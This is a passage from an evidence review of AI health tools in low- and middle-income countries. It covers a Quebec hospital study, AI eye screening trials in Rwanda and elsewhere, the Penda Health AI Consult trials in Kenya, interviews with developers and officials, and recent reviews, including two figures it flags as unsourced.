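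Alami, Lehoux and Jean-Paul Fortin, another of the paper's ten authors, later took part in a study of how well digital technologies in a hospital can follow such principles. *To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles of Responsible Innovation?* (Alami, Lehoux and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews between March and July 2021 with 29 of the 42 people invited at a large teaching hospital in Quebec. The interviewees included managers, clinicians, lawyers, purchasing staff, five technology suppliers and four patients. The questions followed the nine attributes of the responsible innovation framework.

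In the 2024 study, the researchers include their own 2020 debate article among the many "statements of principle" on responsible digital technology, and observe that there is little evidence on how to put such principles into practice.

The study has obvious limits. Hospital management supplied the first list of people to interview, though the researchers added others. One co-author worked in a hospital department that had facilitated the study, but the authors report that the team was independent. Interviews can show what staff see as obstacles, but not whether removing them would help patients. The authors also warn that the framework would apply differently in low- or middle-income countries, so the study does not test the building blocks in the places they were written for.

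The hospital had 115 digital projects, 87 of them involving AI. Of those 87, the authors list 64 as in development or testing, 18 as installed or being installed, one as withdrawn and only four as in sustained use. Many may not have reached sustained use because they were new. Still, the 2020 article had warned that some poor countries might never get AI past the pilot phase, and even this hospital, with more than 14,000 staff, had not got most of its AI projects past that phase.

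Interviewees broadly agreed with the principles but described how hard they were to follow. Some technologies arrived because a company wanted to sell them, and clinical staff asked what problem they were supposed to solve. The hospital did not systematically check whether a tool was still useful after installation, and it lacked the expertise to judge environmental claims. A district hospital in Niger is unlikely to have expertise that an institution of this size lacks. Some staff in Quebec also associated frugal technology with low quality or with poor countries. This prejudice might be a smaller obstacle in a clinic that can afford nothing else, because its staff have less reason to share it.

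Interviewees also described commercial problems that the debate article had barely touched. An investment fund bought a start-up that supplied the hospital, and the company then withdrew its product because the hospital's needs were too specific to be profitable. Another supplier charged the hospital for access to its own data. Alami and colleagues recommend a scoring tool that Lehoux's group published in 2023, which buyers can use to compare digital products on all five value domains. The tool gives a health ministry the kind of criteria that the 2020 article lacked. A score would not remove the legal obstacles, though, since Quebec's purchasing rules left the hospital little room to favour a supplier with a better business model or a smaller environmental footprint.

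The findings on inclusion are most relevant to the "seat at the table". The hospital was known as a pioneer in involving patients, but some managers and patients felt that it sometimes consulted them only to justify decisions it had already made. Quebec's rules also prohibited paying patients for work outside research projects, so the volunteers tended to be retired, educated or well off. For one project, staff had found a single mother from a disadvantaged area who was willing to take part, but the hospital had to refuse when she asked for grocery coupons to make it easier.

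## What trials and field studies since 2020 show about the paper's claims

Alami and colleagues had good reason to complain in 2020 that few people had tested AI tools in poorer countries. In *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries*, Ciecierski-Holmes, Singh and colleagues (2022) looked for evaluations of AI in real use up to September 2021. They screened 1,104 articles and kept ten. Eight came from upper-middle-income countries, four of them from China, and only one of the ten was a randomised trial.

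The trial in Malawi involved 1,462 adults with symptoms of tuberculosis. Patients started treatment sooner when a program read their chest X-rays than when clinics relied on the standard sputum test. But Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues list cost-effectiveness as a weakness of the tool, and in their 2020 article Alami, Lehoux and colleagues wanted health ministries to check value for money, among other things. Researchers have since run more trials, mostly for reasons unrelated to the article, but the results bear on several of its claims.

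### Screening, and whether patients turn up

The claim about follow-up care now has the most direct evidence. In 2021 the RAIDERS trial tested AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. At four clinics in and near Kigali, Rwanda, a program analyzed eye photographs from 823 people with diabetes and flagged 275 for referral. The researchers randomly assigned these 275 to hear the result immediately or to wait three to five days for a human to grade the images.

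Within 30 days of hearing that they needed a referral, 70 of the 136 people in the immediate group (51.5%) had gone to the appointment, compared with 55 of the 139 (39.6%) in the group that waited. An immediate answer therefore brought in about 12 more people out of every 100, a benefit of AI that the 2020 article did not consider. But nearly half of the immediate group still did not go, which is the problem Alami and colleagues had warned about.

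The result is also statistically fragile, since the difference would have missed the usual threshold for significance if one fewer person in the immediate group had attended. The trial measured attendance, which is only the first step towards treatment. Orbis, the eye-care charity whose Cybersight AI tool did the screening, reports that over 99% of patients were satisfied with it, but satisfied patients may still be unable to afford the bus fare to the hospital.

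Men's odds of going to the appointment were about twice women's. *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities*, a 2025 review, rates the trial as reaching rural and older people but not women. The trial can't explain the gap between men and women, but the gap fits the concern in the 2020 article about women whose access to care depends on someone else.

Other studies suggest that much of the benefit comes from reorganising care around the program. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) combines six studies, some not randomised. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening as after usual care, but results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect at any one clinic. The effect was largest where clinics had switched from referring patients routinely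 to referring only those who needed it. Four of the six studies also included efforts to persuade patients to go. These findings are decent support for the article's argument that a tool's value depends on the system around it.

At a health centre in South Africa, where staff used AI alongside ordinary eye screening, an optometrist referred 79 people to an eye specialist. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* gives outcomes for only 25 of them. Six clearly benefited from cataract surgery and two from immediate treatment for severe glaucoma. It is unclear from the study whether the other 54 went untreated or the researchers lost track of them. In either case, the health centre could not have known whether its screening was working.

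A planned trial in Tanzania should provide firmer evidence. According to its protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the trial will involve 2,364 people, and the control group will wait two to four weeks for results. The researchers will count attendance only among people who truly need a referral, so false positives can't inflate the figure.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

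The best evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. The tool then shows green if the model found no problem, yellow if there is a comment the officer may want to read, or red if there is a warning the officer must read before continuing. The officer can ignore the warning after reading it.

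Two studies tested the tool between January and July 2025. Both randomly assigned officers to work with or without it. The first was *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). The second was a full clinical trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026).

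| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 103 clinicians, 16 clinics |
| Main measure | Errors, as judged by doctors reading the notes of 5,666 visits | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
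| Other results for patients | 3.8% not feeling better with AI, 4.3% without; not significant | No significant difference in deaths and hospital stays |
| Funding | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| OpenAI's part | Chose the doctors who rated the visits; helped analyse and report the results | None in the trial; had given Penda computing credits and technical advice |

Korom and colleagues' figures imply that doctors found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits conducted without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half of them. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

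This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which sells the model, although the raters did not know which visits had involved AI. Second, the raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care.

The trial by Agweyu and colleagues avoids the second problem because staff phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.77, meaning lower odds of failure with AI. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly spread, with one clinic contributing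 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may help a little or not at all.

A small benefit would have been hard to detect. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without AI, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. A tool can also matter a great deal to one patient without noticeably changing the average. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer credits AI Consult with finding a baby's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed, though one account can't show how often this happens.

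In their 2020 article, Alami and colleagues expected clinicians to rely too much on AI and lose skill. In Kenya, the more immediate problem was that clinicians ignored it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings for Agweyu's team and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases. In the earlier study, they acted on the warnings much more after Penda introduced coaching and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning, or at least learning to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether skills decline.

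Diagnosis in the trial also often didn't lead to treatment. Only 59 of the 285 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment, and the share was no higher with AI. About one in 18 of the people whom officers classed as at risk of diabetes got a test. Some of the patients with high blood pressure may reasonably have received advice or a second appointment instead of a drug. But better notes weren't enough to get most of these people treated or tested.

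AI looks less favourable when compared with other uses of money than it does in the headline results. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced simple rule-based reminders, without AI, along with other efforts to improve care. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines at Penda rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. They turned to AI because fixed rules covered only some common conditions. A clinic with neither system might do better to start with rule-based reminders.

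The language model cost only $0.04 per patient in the trial, and spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. The $0.04 excludes the electronic records, the engineers and the coaching, so a ministry could not budget for the tool from that figure alone.

### Do general-purpose models solve the data problem?

General-purpose models have weakened the 2020 article's argument about scarce local training data, because a clinic with little of that data can now have a tool that gives mostly sensible advice. Penda's staff wrote instructions for GPT-4o rather than training it on data from their own patients. The instructions included a summary of clinical guidelines, a description of the clinics and examples of what should trigger each colour.

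But checking whether the advice is sensible still requires local data. Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, and its managers could follow more than 8,000 model responses a day. A clinic with paper files could not run AI Consult in this form or check its advice.

Good local data can also improve a general model. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) gave a model extra training on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health in Nigeria. Its overall score on 100 test questions rose by 4.9%. They warn that extra training on poor data may make a model worse. They work for HelpMum, which built the improved model, and they tested its answers to questions but did not measure effects on mothers.

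Language remains a problem. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) tested models on malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, using Nigerian guidance and conditions common in the north of the country. The models did not reliably answer in the language of the question. A doctor might be able to work around this, but a patient using a chatbot alone may not.

A model also can't supply a drug that the pharmacy doesn't have. The 2020 article gave no example of AI recommending unavailable treatment, although one had already been published. Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues describe a 2019 study of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer program, at a Chinese hospital. Agreement between the program and the doctors ranged from 12% to 96% depending on the cancer, partly because some of its suggestions were too expensive or not available. Penda's staff had to stop GPT-4o from recommending tests their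 clinics couldn't do. Telling the model what the clinics had could reduce this kind of error, but it couldn't fix a drug shortage.

Connectivity is a similar constraint. Ciecierski-Holmes and colleagues report that poor internet inside clinics in Peru made it hard for nurses to upload X-rays to a tuberculosis program, and that the app crashed. Even in Nairobi, AI Consult slowed badly when many officers used it at once, until engineers rewrote part of the code.

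General-purpose models also add a form of dependence that the 2020 article does not cover. OpenAI owns GPT-4o and sets the terms of access. Penda designed its tool so that it could switch to another company's model, but Penda would have to test the new one. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that would not by itself make officers act on it.

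### What developers and officials report

Interviews can reveal problems that a trial in a well-run clinic would miss, though they can't establish how often those problems occur. For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026), Baka, Krischer and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers and entrepreneurs in 13 countries, including Ghana and Indonesia. They recruited mainly among people with grants from Canada's International Development Research Centre, which also funded the study. They did not interview patients or regulators.

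The interviewees largely confirmed the article's view of local expertise. Many had little training in AI ethics, and they described institutions that reacted to problems as they arose and relied on foreign experts for guidelines. They were more critical of regulators. One interviewee from Kenya said, "Innovators are at kilometer ten, and the regulators are just starting to run." Another had offered to train regulators, but many did not know who was responsible for AI, and it took six or seven months to get one agency to start talking.

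An industry interviewee from Mexico said that without a law, companies either got approval abroad to gain credibility or simply launched their product. This is close to the article's forecast about weak oversight. But researchers also complained that ethics committees were too cautious because they didn't understand the technology, so a lack of expertise can delay useful tools as well as let bad ones through.

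Interviewees wanted communities to share in decisions. One explained that in some places a team first has to persuade chiefs and opinion leaders, who then introduce it to everyone else. That may be the only practical way to reach these communities, but a chief's approval does not give women and poor people the "seat at the table" that Alami and colleagues wanted for them.

Wibowo, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *Insights Into the Current and Future State of AI Adoption*, spoke to 31 people in seven Southeast Asian countries in June and July 2023. The participants included academics, investors, health professionals and company staff, but only one regulator and two policy makers. Twenty-six were men, and eight worked in Singapore or Brunei, which are rich countries. When participants called for collaboration, they mostly named governments, companies, universities and health professionals. They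 mentioned patients much less, perhaps because of who took part.

The most useful testimony came from a Thai policy maker, who said that imported programs with impressive published results were less accurate on Thai patients, and wanted hospitals to check each program on their own data. A Thai academic said that some hospitals used AI without the certificate the law requires. In Indonesia, doctors worried about who would be liable for a mistake. Participants from Myanmar gave higher priority to electricity, internet access and political stability.

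HealthAI, a Geneva agency for responsible AI in health, is one of the institutions behind the study by Baka and colleagues. It resembles the international platform that Alami and colleagues proposed. The study's interviews document the need for such a body but don't measure whether HealthAI's help has improved any country's oversight.

The Kenyan trial is a more concrete example of combining outside help with local expertise. PATH, a health organisation based in Seattle, sponsored the trial, researchers in Kenya helped to lead it, and six Kenyan family doctors judged the outcomes. GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* reports that PATH also started a smaller trial in Nigeria, with a toll-free hotline. Such projects can build skills, but a country that depends on foreign grants for each evaluation can't decide alone which tools to test.

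### Recent reviews and two doubtful figures

Research has grown quickly since 2021, but mostly on tools in the early stages of development. Duraisaminathan Valli, Tingle and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries*, found 475 studies up to July 2025, using a broad definition of surgery that included eye screening. China accounted for 305 of them and low-income countries for five. Only 12 studies involved a tool in use with patients, mostly as a pilot, and nine were randomised trials. The concern in the 2020 article that AI would remain stuck at the pilot stage still looks reasonable, though a review of published studies can miss tools that clinics use without publishing about them.

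Shahid, Nisha and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare*, cover more of the 2020 article's themes. They cite the article for local leadership as one of "five building blocks", repeating its counting error. They also state that over 60% of AI tools in LMICs rely on data from high-income countries and that fewer than 10% of health institutions offer structured AI training, which would strongly support the article.

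Neither figure is safe to repeat, because both appear in the abstract and highlights but the body of the article gives no count or source for either. The first also has a different meaning in the abstract, which says that over 60% of models use "non-representative datasets"; these could be local. The review covers 60 publications, not a sample of tools or hospitals, and Shahid and colleagues say that their numbers indicate trends and are not precise.

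Two individual studies are more informative. In one, a program from a high-income country performed significantly worse at a hospital in Vietnam. The 2020 article lacked this kind of measurement. In the other, a tuberculosis program made in Mumbai caught 71% of cases in India and correctly cleared 80% of people without the disease. Locally developed tools can also be inaccurate, so buyers need to test them too.

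### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Across the trials, interviews and reviews, good performance on test data was a poor predictor of what happens in a clinic. They also shared some of the reasons, such as staff ignoring the program, slow connections and patients never reaching a specialist. This supports the 2020 article's focus on health systems over single devices.

Many interviewees and reviewers consider training on local patients' data essential, but Penda got mostly sound advice from an American model given Kenyan instructions. The difference is partly due to the kind of program involved. A program that reads X-rays or eye photographs can fail if the images or patients differ from those it was trained on, and written instructions won't fix that. A language model can follow a national guideline if someone includes it in the prompt, but both kinds of program still need local testing.

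The two Kenyan studies also had different results, since fewer recorded errors did not lead to a detectable improvement in patients' health. The simplest explanation is that most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so even a useful correction often changes little within two weeks. The raters may also have rewarded good notes. For a ministry deciding what to buy, the trial deserves more weight because it measured patient outcomes and OpenAI had no part in it.

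On oversight, interviewees describe regulators who can't keep up, yet the Kenyan trial found no sign that the tool, AI Consult, had harmed anyone. But the trial had protections that ordinary clinics lack, including an independent safety board and researchers who phoned patients afterwards. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so once a trial like this ends, the clinic that uses the tool may be the only one still checking it.
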